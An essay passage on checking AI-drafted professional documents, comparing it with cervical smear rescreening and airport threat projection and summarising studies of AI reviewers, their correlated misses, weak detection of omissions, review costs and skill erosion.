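Laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer face a problem much like reviewing good AI drafts. Nearly all the slides are normal, and a missed abnormality may not be discovered for years. Congress tightened the American rules in 1988, after press reports that overworked screeners had missed cancers. A laboratory must now rescreen at least 10% of the smears its screeners read as negative, including some from higher-risk patients, before it reports those results. No screener may examine more than 100 slides a day.

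Rescreening a random 10% of negative Pap smears catches few errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 negative smears are abnormal. A random 10% would include two of them on average, and a second screener who finds 80% of abnormal smears would correct 1.6. A quick second look at all 1,000 would correct 8, even if it found only 40% of the abnormal ones. Arbyn and Schenck (2000) pooled studies of such quick looks in *Detection of False-Negative Pap Smears by Rapid Reviewing* and concluded that they work better than full rescreening of a random 10%. British laboratories adopted the quick look for all negative smears.

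The 10% sample is more useful as a measurement. It gives the laboratory a running estimate of how many abnormal smears its screeners miss, and it may show that a particular screener has a problem. Re-performing a sample of AI-drafted memos does the same for a firm. It also tests for omissions, because the second person starts from the sources.

Airports continuously measure their screeners' performance with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A message then shows the screener that the threat was fake if they stopped the bag, or what they missed if they let it through. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners who might never see a real bomb get regular practice.

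There is little evidence that this raises detection in real airports, partly because governments keep detection rates secret. The best support is still the laboratory finding that bursts of frequent targets with feedback help people find rare ones. American screeners already used threat projection in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons and explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers hid the items on their bodies, where an X-ray of the bags could not show them, so good results on planted threats are weak evidence of how well screening works on routes that nobody tests.

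A firm can plant errors in AI drafts in much the same way, by changing a rent or deleting a guarantee before the draft reaches the reviewer. A few practical points decide whether the result means anything:

- About half of the planted errors should be omissions, or reviewers will look better than they are.
- The numbers must be large enough. A reviewer who finds 20 of 40 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 65%.
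- Some unaltered drafts should go into the test, to expose reviewers who object to everything.
- Someone has to remove every planted error that the reviewer missed before the draft goes to sign-off. A firm that can't guarantee this should plant errors only in copies of old files.

### Can an AI system check another's draft?

AI reviewers are already worth running on most drafts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. Some errors were altered statements and others were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers calculated their main measure.

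The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 4 cents each, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The other seven were all omissions. Newer models have since replaced several of these systems, so the ranking matters less than the kind of error they all missed.

A review that catches errors at low cost can still give the firm a lot to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. If a professional needs two minutes to deal with each comment, one paper takes about an hour and 42 minutes.

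Litvak's results also suggest that AI reviewers are not independent of one another. If the 11 systems' misses had been statistically independent, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. In fact, all 11 missed 7 in 100 errors. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so asking a model to check its own draft again adds little. Adding different models did help, which suggests that they are only partly alike in what they miss.

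Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one large set of tests. Errors were more similar between models from the same developer, and also between the most accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A model from the same family as the one that wrote the draft is therefore the weakest choice of reviewer, and Hong's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work is another reason to avoid it. A model from a different family is better, but a firm shouldn't treat it as a second, independent professional.

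Omissions remain the main weakness. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. An AI judge read the consultation transcript and assessed each note. Counting ties as half, the eight versions of the judge ranked the sound note higher in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was a false or altered statement, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%.

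The researchers tried five remedies:

- telling the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy;
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no;
- asking eight times and combining the answers;
- rewording the instructions;
- letting a program search for better instructions.

Some of these made the judge flag more notes, but none made it usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones.

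It helped to have the system first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. Answering "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" takes only a simple search, whereas "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to look for. Here is what the measured rates would mean for 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an omission.

| AI reviewer | Omissions found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 800 |
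|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary judges | 17 | 52 |
| List the facts, then check each in separate steps | 49 | 22 |
| The same procedure in a single request | 74 | 50 |

Even the best method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both list-based methods failed when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The ordinary judges had no time to reason, to match the budgets companies use in practice, and the single-request method worked only when the model had time to reason. Better models with more time to reason may well catch more omissions, but they still couldn't find a fact that isn't in the documents they receive, such as the tenant's letter.

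People and AI judges seem to miss different errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages to patients, while two versions of an AI judge flagged 43 and 36. The physicians flagged more faults in clinical reasoning, and the AI judges flagged more in wording and clarity. It makes sense to run the AI review first, fix what it finds, and spend the human reviewer's time on reasoning and missing facts.

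AI reviewers do even worse at judging the quality of work. Baig and colleagues asked models to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work.

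With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, a firm has little reason to let an AI reviewer decide whether a legal strategy or a consultant's main recommendation is sound.

### What the extra checking costs

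One objection to better review is that it uses up the time that AI saves. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases in which the AI drafts were about as good as the physicians' own reports and needed changes to only about 8% of the content. The physicians still reported no significant time savings, because they had to verify everything.

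A firm should normally add links to sources, programs that check totals and an AI reviewer before it adds a second human reviewer, because they take far less time per draft. Suppose 100 drafts contain 20 serious errors, and a half-hour review of each draft catches 10 of them. Having a second person review every draft for half an hour takes another 50 hours. If that person catches half of the remaining errors, each extra error caught takes 10 hours. That is worthwhile for a merger report but far too long for a routine letter, so the firm should normally save the second person for work where a missed error would do serious harm. Sometimes drafting by hand takes less time than reviewing an AI draft properly.

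Reviewers may catch fewer errors when they have to fix the ones they find. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, participants who had to correct every AI error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. A junior who must spend an hour fixing each error they report has the same reason to overlook one. The firm could send the draft back to whoever ran the system for correction, or at least count correction time separately from review time.

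*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared ways for nine eye doctors to answer patients' questions. Telling the model what to change took less effort than editing its draft directly, but it introduced errors. Anyone who corrects a draft this way needs to read the whole new version, including the parts that were right before.

Small firms have a stronger complaint, since they have too few drafts to measure much and nobody to build tests. But some of these methods need no infrastructure. A sole practitioner can write down their own answer before opening the draft and buy a product that links to sources. Small and large firms pay the same per draft for an AI reviewer. A second human reviewer is harder to arrange, although two small practices could review each other's work if their clients consent.

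Smear laboratories offer a useful precedent for measuring reviewers. American rules require screeners to take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. Approved outside organizations supply the test, so a laboratory with two screeners can take the same kind as one with fifty. A bar association or an accounting institute could supply a similar test using AI drafts. The test would need to be replaced often and designed with some care. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them.

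### Reviewers who no longer draft

The remaining objection is that people who stop doing the work may lose the ability to judge it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this among experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centers introduced it and 22.4% afterward. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

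In a closer case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that relied for years on software to handle fixed assets. Its staff gradually lost the skill to do the work themselves, and neither they nor their managers noticed until the firm stopped using the software. One case can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a firm shouldn't expect its reviewers to report their own loss of skill.

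Juniors may be affected more, because they would never acquire the skill. Managers who review leases today learned what people leave out of lease memos by writing bad memos themselves.

Some of the methods above also give people practice at doing the work themselves. Berger and colleagues list skill loss among the risks of the usual arrangement, where people only react to AI advice. In the confirmation tree, the first person does every case without help. Re-performance also provides practice, and the firm can choose how much of it to do. If juniors write one memo in twenty from the sources without AI, and a manager compares it with the AI's version, the juniors learn to draft, the manager stays in practice, and the firm finds out what its system leaves out. Nobody has tested how much drafting it takes to keep the skill, and one in twenty may be too little.
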